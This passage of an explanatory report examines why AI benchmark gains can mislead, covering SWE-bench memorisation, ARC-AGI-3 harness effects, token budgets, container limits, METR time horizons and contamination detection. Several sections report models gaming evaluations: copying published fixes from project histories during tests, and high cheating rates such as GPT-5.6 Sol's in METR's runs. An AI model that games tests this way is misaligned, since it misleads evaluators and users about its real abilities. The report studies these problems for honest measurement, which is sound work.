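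Anthropic concluded that memorisation does not explain Mythos Preview's improvement over Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench. It removed the items on which its models' answers looked most memorised, between 8% and 15% of each SWE-bench version it used, and Mythos Preview's lead shrank by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic acknowledges that its detectors are imperfect and that Mythos Preview may have memorised some of the harder items.

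This is good evidence that most of the lead doesn't come from reproducing known fixes. It is weaker evidence for the faulty items, where a model may need to have memorised only one name or setting. A solution that contains the right function name but is otherwise original might not look memorised.

A score below the ceiling doesn't prove that a model lacks inside knowledge, either. Suppose a model scores 80% on Verified by solving 400 of its 500 items, including 31 of the faulty ones. It has solved 369 of the 418 sound items, or 88%. Another model that scores 80% without solving any faulty items has solved 96% of the sound ones, and is better at programming.

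### Answers taken from project histories

A model that doesn't remember a fix may still be able to look it up during the test. SWE-bench items come from problems that developers have already solved, so the solution is usually on the web. In some versions of the test, the solution was also in the project history that came with the code.

For the coding company Cursor, Jain measured the size of this effect in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* by running models on Pro twice, first with open access and then with the history hidden and the internet restricted. Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, but the later Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The OpenAI models in the study generally lost less.

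An automated review of Opus 4.8's attempts found that 63% of its successful solutions had used the published fix. Those solutions account for about 55 points of its 87.1% score, but the score fell by only 14 points when the model could no longer look anything up, so it could apparently solve about three quarters of those items by itself. Dan and colleagues found a similar pattern. One frontier model had copied the reference solution on 351 items that it passed, and it still passed 237 of them after the researchers blocked access. The other 114 items accounted for 15.6 points. Counting copied answers therefore exaggerates how much copying inflates the score, and rerunning the test with the answers blocked is a better measure.

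Copied answers don't necessarily inflate published scores. Anthropic reported 69.2% for Opus 4.8 on Pro, lower than Jain's result with access to the answers blocked. The harnesses differ, but copied answers seem unlikely to account for much of Anthropic's figure. CAIS also hid the project histories and blocked GitHub, and it measured Opus 4.6 at 56.7%, slightly above the 53.4% Anthropic reported.

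In June 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced a hard subset of Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents because, according to The Decoder, some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex harness, had scored only 31 on the Pro subset. After the replacement, its index score rose from 65 to 76, and it overtook Opus 4.8, which had 73. DeepSWE also had different tasks, so copying may explain only part of these changes.

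The index has since changed its coding tasks again. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* now lists FrontierCode, which gives an attempt zero if checks of its record show that the agent looked up the original fix.

### How much of the rise was real?

Much of the rise in SWE-bench Verified scores probably reflected real progress. Although OpenAI criticises the benchmark, it says that Verified gave "a strong signal of capability progress" after its release. When models solved a third of the items, they could still improve on plenty of sound ones, so a few dozen impossible items hardly mattered.

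Faults also distort a comparison less than they distort a level, as long as they affect both models equally. Suppose that neither model in the Verified comparison passed any of the 82 faulty items. Their scores on the 418 sound items are then 74.9 / 0.836 and 80.9 / 0.836:

| | All 500 items | 418 sound items |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 74.9% | 89.6% |
| Later model | 80.9% | 96.8% |
| Gain | 6.0 points | 7.2 points |

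The faults lower the later model's score by about 16 points but reduce its measured gain by only 1.2 points. On this assumption, progress before February 2026 slowed less than it appeared to. The best model's failure rate on sound items would have fallen from about 10% to 3%, which is rapid progress.

The early gains on Pro also hold up under the strictest checks available. With access to the answers blocked, CAIS measured 51.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 56.7% for Opus 4.6, close to what Anthropic had reported. Looking up fixes therefore can't explain most of the rise from GPT-5's 23.3% to above 50%, although harnesses and memory may have contributed.

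In a later version of the *SWE-Bench Pro* paper, the best models tested solved just under 45% of the public items but fewer than 20% of the proprietary ones, whose code isn't on the web. The private projects may be harder, so prior exposure to the public code may not explain the whole gap.

The argument from constant faults fails when a fault stops affecting both models equally. Jain's experiment is the clearest example. Open access added less than one point to Opus 4.6's score and 14 points to Opus 4.8's, so it inflated the gain between them by more than 13 points. The items and harness were the same for both models, but the newer one looked up the answers far more often, or with more success.

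Gains near the benchmark's ceiling can also come from faulty items. Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% on Verified and Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, a gain of 13.1 points. If sound items make up 83.6% of the benchmark and Opus 4.6 passed none of the faulty ones, at most 2.8 points of the gain can have come from sound items. If Opus 4.6 passed 31 faulty items, as GPT-5.2 did, the limit is 9 points. In either case, some of the gain must have come from items whose tests measure programming poorly.

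Finally, somebody may repair the benchmark between releases. Scale's engineers spent 404 hours checking the items that two AI-assisted audits had flagged. When they corrected a task description, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution had to solve the new version and pass the hidden tests. The repaired benchmark, V2, keeps 642 items. During the test, an agent can reach only the model itself over the internet, and grading uses a clean copy of the project.

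On V2, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, Fable 5.1 99.1% and GPT-6 Astra 96.9%. Opus 5's score is 19 points higher than Mythos 5's 80.3% on the old version, but part of that gain comes from the repairs. For example, no system had solved the scanner task before Scale added the missing instruction about ".app". All five systems in Scale's comparison solved it afterwards.

These scores are strong evidence that the best models can now do this kind of work, since models can no longer look up the fix and nearly all the faults that blocked good solutions are gone. However, Dan and colleagues point out that the models may still remember fixes from training, because the projects are older than the models. V2 also can't measure much further progress among the best models. Opus 5 failed four of the 642 items, so a perfect successor could gain only 0.6 points.

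## How much of an agentic gain comes from the test set-up?

Changing the harness, the token budget or the machine between two releases can have almost no effect on an agentic score or shift it by a large part of the scale. Nearly doubling the token budget added 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, while a different harness added 37 points on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3.

### ARC-AGI-3 under two harnesses

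ARC-AGI-3 consists of two-dimensional, turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, rules and goal by trial and error. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, first tested about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve every game (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with the median person who completed each level. This is a fairly demanding standard, as the average human tester scores about 48% according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

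Frontier models scored under 1% when ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. That run used a harness adapted to OpenAI's models, but the same model scored 70.3% on the standard harness.

| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
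|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The harnesses differ mainly in how much of the model's earlier work they keep. OpenAI's models write private reasoning before each action. OpenAI looked into Sol's low score and found that the official harness threw this reasoning away after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Sol therefore had to work out each game repeatedly.

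The adapted harness keeps the reasoning and, when the conversation gets too long, replaces the older parts with a summary (compaction). When OpenAI ran Sol on the benchmark's public games with both settings on, its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

The harness also changed how much the effort setting affected GPT-6 Astra's score. On the standard harness, the model scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. On the adapted harness, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six settings. With reasoning turned off, it scored 35.2% on the standard harness, twice its score at low effort, possibly because it then did more of its thinking in the visible notes, which the harness keeps.

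OpenAI argues that testers should use the settings its customers get, since it trains and sells its models with them. ARC Prize wants one minimal interface for every company's models, and thinks a truly general system should cope with it. Both positions are reasonable, because the adapted harness better shows what customers can expect from OpenAI's product, while the standard one is better for comparing companies. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from both harnesses.

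Comparing a score from one column with a score from the other is misleading. The Next Web reported a rise from 7.8% to 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, which compares Sol on the standard harness with Astra on the adapted one. OpenAI's announcement also leads with the 99.9%. If both models use the standard harness, the gain is 55 points instead of 92 (assuming ARC Prize didn't change that harness in between). That is still a very large gain, and a change of harness doesn't explain it.

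The choice of harness can also hide progress or reverse a ranking. GPT-6.2 Astra improved on GPT-6 Astra by 7.6 points on the standard harness but by only 0.1 on the adapted one, where scores were already near 100%. On the standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to Mowshowitz, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%. A reader who compared that 79% with OpenAI's 100% on the adapted harness would rank GPT-6.2 Astra higher.

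Other harnesses do more than preserve memory. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with it, against 30.16% with the standard one. The company is advertising its product, and if the two scores come from different sets of games, the harness doesn't explain the whole 70-point difference. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which lets the model write and run its own programs. For one maze game, Astra wrote separate programs to find a route, handle combat and predict patrols' movements. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the people it tested had no such tools.

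### Larger budgets and repeated attempts

ARC-AGI-3 is an extreme case. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader picture, with tests of several generations of models under the same conditions. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI.

The main experiment tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. All six used the same simple harness and prompts on items from five benchmarks: Terminal-Bench 2.0 (86 tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (100), Humanity's Last Exam (100), the hard part of the medical benchmark HealthBench (100) and FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems (12).

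The models had far looser limits than usual. Each attempt had a limit of 5 million to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark, and the harness summarised earlier parts of the conversation once the conversation passed 130,000 tokens. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run, but a judge model ended the run after three or more consecutive equivalent answers to prevent loops.

Each model attempted each task five times under each of two feedback conditions. In the first, the harness told the model only that it had saved the answer. In the second, it told the model whether the answer was correct, and the run ended at the first correct one. Under both conditions a run counted as solved if any of its answers was right. (HealthBench gives partial credit, so there the best answer counted.)

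This rule is generous, because a user without an answer key can't tell which of several answers to keep. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer in runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks, but not on SWE-Bench Pro.

The first table compares the usual token budget for each benchmark with the larger one in the study. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget, so that gains can be roughly compared across benchmarks.

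| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

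Terminal-Bench scores rose by only 1.3 points, but the budget grew by little more than a third, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench do seem insensitive to larger budgets, at least in this harness. However, the usual budgets for the two coding benchmarks vary widely, and the table uses the upper end. Some testers give models as little as 473,000 tokens on SWE-Bench Pro, and a larger budget might add more to those scores.

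Results on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam also vary widely between models, with a spread of about 10 points either side of each average. On FrontierMath, 11.7 points equals between one and two problems.

Repeated attempts raised the solve rate on every benchmark. The next table shows the increase from the first answer to the best result after resubmission. The last column shows the result of dividing the whole token budget among ten independent runs and counting a task as solved if any run succeeded.

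| Benchmark | Resubmission without feedback | Resubmission with feedback | Ten short runs instead of one long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | +9.3 | +25.2 | +18.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +12.7 | +16.0 | +2.8 |
| HealthBench | +12.7 | +15.7 | +28.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | +8.4 | +12.4 | +6.3 |
| FrontierMath | +5.3 | +7.5 | +2.8 |

On average over the two conditions, resubmission added 14.4 points on SWE-Bench Pro, almost fifty times as much as the larger token budget. (These gains overlap with those from the budget, since every extra answer uses tokens, so one can't add them together.)

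Feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where models kept finding new correct answers for about a dozen submissions. A model that can keep submitting answers until one is marked correct is partly guessing, and few people with a hard academic question have something that can tell them whether each answer is right. Feedback is more realistic in programming, where an agent can often run tests to check its work.

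These changes didn't help old and new models equally, which is the main problem for comparing releases. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets, while the later ones generally kept improving, so a large budget can widen the gain between generations. Extra attempts tended to narrow it. Resubmission helped newer models less on Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench because they more often got the answer right the first time. Dividing the budget among ten runs also tended to help newer models less on all five benchmarks, and GPT-5.4 did worse on FrontierMath that way than in one long run. These patterns are tentative because they come from only six models.

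McFadyen and colleagues also used the institute's earlier cybersecurity data. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving as they approached a limit of 50 million tokens, so a score at a lower limit would have understated what the models could do.

These results all come from one harness, and a more elaborate one might produce different gains. The researchers also used only part of most benchmarks, so their absolute scores aren't comparable with published ones. The comparison between old and new models is still sound, because every model was given the same tasks under the same conditions.

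### New tasks, fewer tokens or fewer failures

A higher score at a given budget can mean that the new model solves tasks the old one never could. It can also mean that it solves the same tasks more often, or that it finishes them before the tokens run out. McFadyen and colleagues separated these by looking at individual tasks:

- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent runs. One success might be luck.
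- Efficiency is the number of output tokens it needs to solve a task within its reach.
- Reliability is the share of runs in which it solves such a task.

If nearly all successes fall on tasks within reach, and the budget is large enough, the score is roughly reach × reliability. In an invented example, the old model has 60% of the tasks within reach and solves those in 80% of runs, so it scores 48%. The new model has 70% within reach and solves those in 90% of runs, so it scores 63%. Better reach alone would have added 8 points and better reliability alone 6. The remaining point of the 15-point gain comes from combining the two.

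This product doesn't include efficiency, but token use matters when the token limit is low. If the old model needs 2 million tokens for a task and the new one needs 800,000, a limit of 1 million makes the old model fail and lets the new one succeed, even though both could finish the task with a higher limit.

The researchers estimated how each component changed across model generations, adjusting for task difficulty. The table shows which changes were statistically significant.

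| Benchmark | Reach | Efficiency | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercises | Better | Better | Better |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Better | Better | Better |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Better | Better | Better |
| FrontierMath | Better | No clear change | Better |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Better | No clear change | Better |
| HealthBench | Better | Better | No clear change |

Reach improved everywhere, and on the hacking exercises, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench the improvement was concentrated on the harder tasks, as one would hope if the models had gained new abilities. Harder tasks usually take more tokens, so a model that solves more of them could look less efficient than it is. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on tasks that every model could solve, and the general pattern stayed the same.

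The reliability result is compatible with Rabanser and colleagues' finding that consistency had improved little, because the two studies used different measures. On Rabanser and colleagues' measure, a model that fails a task every time gets full marks. McFadyen and colleagues counted only tasks that a model could solve, and they gave it many chances to correct itself within each run. A model can easily improve on their measure without improving much on Rabanser and colleagues'.

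### Memory limits, time limits and crashes

Even with the same harness and token budget, an agent's score depends on the computer it runs on. An agent on Terminal-Bench installs software, compiles programs and runs tests inside a container, a closed-off part of a machine with its own share of memory and processing power. The system controls that share with two settings, the amount it reserves for the container and the limit at which it shuts the container down.

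In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers set the guaranteed memory and the memory limit to the same value, which left no margin for a brief rise in memory use. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's scores also did not match the official leaderboard, which used a more lenient system.

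The engineers then ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 at six resource levels, ranging from exactly what the benchmark specifies for each container to no cap.

| Resources | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| As specified | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the specification | 2.1% | No clear change |
| No cap | 0.5% | About 6 points higher than as specified |

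Up to three times the specification, the main effect of extra memory was to prevent crashes. The score hardly changed, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose by almost 4 points while crashes fell by only 1.6 points, so the agent must have solved tasks it couldn't solve before. More memory let it install large packages and run heavy test suites.

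One task involves fitting a statistical network. Some models first install the usual Python data-science packages, and under a tight memory limit the container runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in tools, which needs far less memory. The task therefore favours models that use little memory when the limit is tight, and models that use heavy tools well when it is generous. Neither is wrong to test, but a gain measured between runs with different limits mixes the two abilities.

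The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. The engineers ran 227 of its problems ten times each, and the score rose by 1.54 points when they provided five times the memory. Anthropic concludes that readers should be sceptical of differences below 3 points on agentic coding leaderboards unless the testers document and match their configurations. That threshold seems about right for moderate differences in resources, but Anthropic's own 6-point result suggests a higher one for extreme differences.

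Time limits have a similar effect. A limit in hours penalises a slow connection as well as a slow model. Anthropic's engineers noticed, though they didn't measure it formally, that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the service was busier at some hours. A token budget doesn't depend on speed, but it can still cut runs short. In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, about a third of the Terminal-Bench runs without feedback ended because they ran out of tokens, compared with 2% on Humanity's Last Exam.

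Testers sometimes can't run every item. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 items in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. If a model solved 70% of the 477, counting the other 23 as failures would lower its score by about 3 points. A comparison with a later model should use the same 477 items.

### METR's time horizon

A pass rate also depends on how hard the tasks are, so pass rates from different benchmarks can't be compared directly. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tries to put them on a common scale by measuring a task's difficulty as the time a human expert needs to complete it. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, on this scale, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only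 minutes to finish a task that takes an expert two hours.

To get this number, METR first pays skilled people to attempt its tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The human time for a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts. The model then makes six runs at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

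Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is one half. The 80% horizon is h × 0.25^(1/b), so if b is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours.

The curve is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

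A time horizon estimate is precise only if the suite has enough tasks both shorter and longer than it. In January METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. Estimates for existing models changed, mainly because of the new tasks and random variation, so horizons from the old and new suites aren't directly comparable. Within weeks, METR (2026) reported that the larger suite was nearly saturated too.

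Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a time horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because there are few very long tasks and the time a human would need for many of them is a guess. When a model solves most of the long tasks, the data give a lower bound on its horizon but hardly any upper bound. By May, METR was warning on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

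*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is METR's next update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. It cites The Information for the finding that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The new tasks fix the shortage of long tasks but make the scale less certain, because the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. Paying several experts to spend weeks on every task would be slow and expensive.

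In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to include uncertainty in the human times. This made the intervals 14% wider, and allowing for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could be 5 or 28 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

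The doubling time is more robust than the horizons themselves because it depends on their ratios. If every human time is twice what it should be, every horizon is also doubled, and the ratio between two models stays the same. An error that grows with task length wouldn't cancel. For example, ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which the available data can't rule out.

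Equal ratios don't always mean equal progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks with a more flexible curve and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. For two recent releases, both with horizons well above 30 minutes, the ratio is a fair summary if both horizons come from the same suite and the interval is reported with them.

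### Runs that score without doing the task

An agent can sometimes pass a test by exploiting a weakness in it or breaking its rules. METR looks for such runs and normally counts them as failures. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice of how to count them affected the result more than anything else. In June, METR (2026) reported that Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested in its usual harness, and gave three estimates from the same runs.

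| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

Sol is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 by the first method, six times better by the second, and more than twenty times better by the third. METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which will sometimes be false. Leaving out the cheating runs avoids that assumption, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for a strong model.

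Cheating rates differ so much between models that they can easily affect a comparison. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published rates from 25 test scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, ranging from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs. These rates come from tests of cheating, so one can't simply subtract them from scores on another benchmark. METR thinks prompts and the exact wording of the task also affect how often a model cheats.

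As an invented example, suppose an old and a new model each make 100 runs. The old model passes 70 but cheats on 20 of those, while the new model passes 72 and cheats on one of those.

| Treatment of the cheating runs | Old model | New model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 70% | 72% | 2 points |
| Leave them out | 62.5% | 71.7% | 9 points |
| Count them as failures | 50% | 71% | 21 points |

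The raw scores make the new model look like a minor update, although it works without cheating far more often. If the newer model cheats more, the raw gain will overstate the improvement.

Closing the loophole and rerunning both models is better than any of the three corrections, as with the copied fixes on SWE-Bench Pro. When Cursor reran that benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8's lead over Composer 2.5 grew from 12.4 points to 19.0.

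### Two models on two set-ups

Testers can separate the effect of a new model from that of a new set-up by running both models on both set-ups. The scores below are invented.

| | Old set-up | New set-up | Gain from the set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 52% | 12 points |
| New model | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| Gain from the model | 10 points | 18 points | |

An announcement that compares the old model's original score with the new model's latest one will show a gain of 30 points, from 40% to 70%. The new model scores only 10 points higher than the old one when both use the old set-up, and 18 points higher when both use the new one. Switching to the new set-up adds 12 points to the old model's score and 20 to the new model's.

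Adding the model's 10 points to the set-up's 12 gives only 22. The other 8 points appear only when the new model and the new set-up come together:

70 − 50 − 52 + 40 = 8

This could happen if the new set-up gives a model a longer memory and the new model makes better use of it. The figure can also be negative, for instance if the new set-up allows extra attempts that help the weaker model more.

No calculation can determine whether those 8 points belong to the model or the set-up. If a single split is needed, averaging the two rows and the two columns gives 14 points to the model and 16 to the set-up. For most purposes, comparing the relevant cells is more useful. A company that already uses the new harness can expect 18 points from the new model, and one that has to keep the old harness can expect 10. A company that changes both will gain 30 points, 12 of which it could have had by changing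 only the harness.

All four scores have sampling error. With 500 items and one run each, the extra effect of 8 points has a standard error of about 4.4 points if one ignores the pairing, so it could be chance. The four tests should therefore use the same items, the same scoring rule and several runs.

Usually one of the four cells is missing. For the move from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the missing cell is Sol's score with the adapted harness on the games ARC Prize uses for its leaderboard. On the public games, the adapted harness raised Sol's score by 25 points, almost tripling it. The same rise in points would take its leaderboard score from 7.8% to about 33%, and the same proportional rise would take it to about 22%. Astra's gain over Sol on the adapted harness would then be 67 or 77 points respectively, compared with 55 on the standard one. Testers could measure the missing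 score directly, but only while OpenAI still offers Sol.

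## Has the model seen the test before?

A newer model may also score higher because its training data contains more of the test. Once a benchmark is public, people copy its items into code repositories, papers and forum posts, and developers gather training data from the same places. The training data for a 2026 model may include pages about a 2024 benchmark that were written after the developer trained its previous model.

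### Five routes of exposure

MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, has an item that asks for a function to flatten a nested list, which means turning a list of lists into one plain list. A model could have prior exposure to it in five ways:

| Route | What the model sees | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Items in the training data | The exercise without a solution | Small |
| Answers in the training data | The exercise with its solution | Higher, mainly on the items it saw |
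| Paraphrases and close variants | Another website's exercise on flattening lists | Higher, sometimes on other items too |
| Training on the same format | Thousands of other short Python exercises | Higher on the whole benchmark |
| Looking answers up | A web page with the solution, found during the test | Higher wherever the search succeeds |

Memorised and looked-up answers raise a score without raising ability. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained the small open model Olmo 3 on exact copies of half the MBPP items, with worked solutions. Its accuracy rose by 16.6 points on that half and by 2.4 points, which is within the margin of error, on the other half.

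Training on test questions seems to raise scores much less when the model isn't shown worked answers. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added questions from six benchmarks to the training of a small Qwen model. When the questions came with worked answers from a stronger model, the average score rose by 8.8 points more than it did with training that excluded the benchmark questions. A short training run that rewarded correct answers but showed no worked ones made no significant difference.

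Close variants and practice on the same format can teach something useful, so a higher score may reflect more ability as well.

### Searching the training data

The most direct check is for developers to search their training data for the test items. A typical program splits each item into overlapping runs of, say, 13 words, searches the training text for them and removes the documents that match. Benchmark makers can help by putting a canary string, a unique code, in every file so that developers can filter out documents containing it. OpenAI recommends strict canary filtering and password protection for published benchmarks.

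A canary string is useless if someone copies an item without it, or if a developer doesn't filter for it. Checking for text overlap misses reworded items and can raise false alarms. For instance, the reading test SQuAD uses passages from Wikipedia, so a model may have read the passages without seeing the questions.

Filters can also miss exact copies of test material. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the logic benchmark ZebraLogic, word for word, in Olmo 3's training data, even though its developers had filtered the data. The developers have since fixed the error. Outsiders could find it only because Olmo's training data are public, unlike those of the leading commercial models.

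Some developers now check whether training data matches test items in meaning as well as wording. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items by exact wording, near-duplicate text and meaning. The comparison leaves out the reference answers, so it could miss a training task that contains the solution to a test item but not the question.

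### The item-order test

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, devised a test that doesn't require the training data. Many benchmarks list their items in an arbitrary order. A model that has never seen the file should have no reason to find that order more probable than any other, whereas a model that has memorised the file may well do so. The test has four steps:

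1. Divide the published list into blocks of neighbouring items.
2. Ask the model how probable it finds the text of each block in the published order.
3. Shuffle the items within the block many times and average the model's log probabilities for the shuffled versions.
4. Subtract this average from the log probability of the published order, and use a t-test to check whether the difference is above zero across all the blocks.

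If the order of the benchmark's examples is arbitrary, the false alarm rate is close to whatever threshold the tester chooses. Few other detection methods have this guarantee.

To see how much the test misses, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on data containing ten planted test sets. The test detected all seven sets planted at least ten times and none of the three planted once. In further trials, detection became reliable at around four copies.

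The test needs the model's probabilities, and *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) points out that most models available only through a company's interface don't provide them. The test also detects only verbatim copies in the published order. It would miss a model that learned SWE-bench fixes from the projects' own websites, because the benchmark's list wasn't in that model's training data.

The order of the questions must also be arbitrary. When Oren and colleagues tried the test on the 57 subject files of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, it flagged 14 of them for models that could not have seen them. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) used the test to flag several multilingual datasets in open models, including XQuAD. But XQuAD has several questions about each passage, so its order may not be arbitrary either.

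### Membership inference

Membership inference is the task of determining whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The simplest method measures the model's loss, which is low when the model predicts each next word well, and labels low-loss texts as seen. Some texts are easy for any model to predict, so other methods compare the loss with a second model's loss, or with how well an ordinary compression program shrinks the text. Another method uses only the words to which the model gives the lowest probability, because the model is unlikely to predict these well unless it has seen the text.

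Researchers score membership inference methods by AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random text from the model's training data above a random text that wasn't in it. Guessing gives 0.5. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested five methods on models with known training data and up to 12 billion parameters. No method scored above 0.6 on any kind of text except computer code.

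It is hard to detect whether a model was trained on a particular text, partly because a large model usually sees each text about once, among billions of others, so each one has little effect on the model. Unseen texts also overlap heavily with the training data. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in unseen Wikipedia articles also appeared in the training data, and for code the figure was 76.9%. Duan and colleagues attribute some earlier successes at detection to differences in date. The seen texts in those studies were older than the unseen ones, so a method could score well by detecting the period a text came from.

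Training many comparison models improves detection somewhat, but *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and Shumailov, 2025) still reports an AUC below 0.7 in practical settings. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) found that membership inference works when it combines evidence from many documents. This is encouraging for benchmarks, since a tester wants to know about hundreds of items at once.

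Fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) leaves clearer traces, but later training can hide them. Wang, Li and colleagues tested ten detection methods on a model fine-tuned on benchmark questions with worked answers, and the best reached an AUC of 0.89. They then gave the model a short round of reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, on clean questions. Detection got worse, but the model still scored 5 points higher than one that had never seen the benchmark questions. When they trained a stronger reasoning model on the benchmark questions as its last step, most methods did little better than guessing. The model had also become more confident on similar questions it hadn't seen, which made them hard to tell apart from the ones it had.

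Contamination during reinforcement learning is also hard to detect, because that training doesn't teach the model to imitate a particular text. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a method for this case. For now, a negative result from membership inference is very weak evidence that a current model hasn't seen the test.

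### Direct questioning and OpenAI's probe

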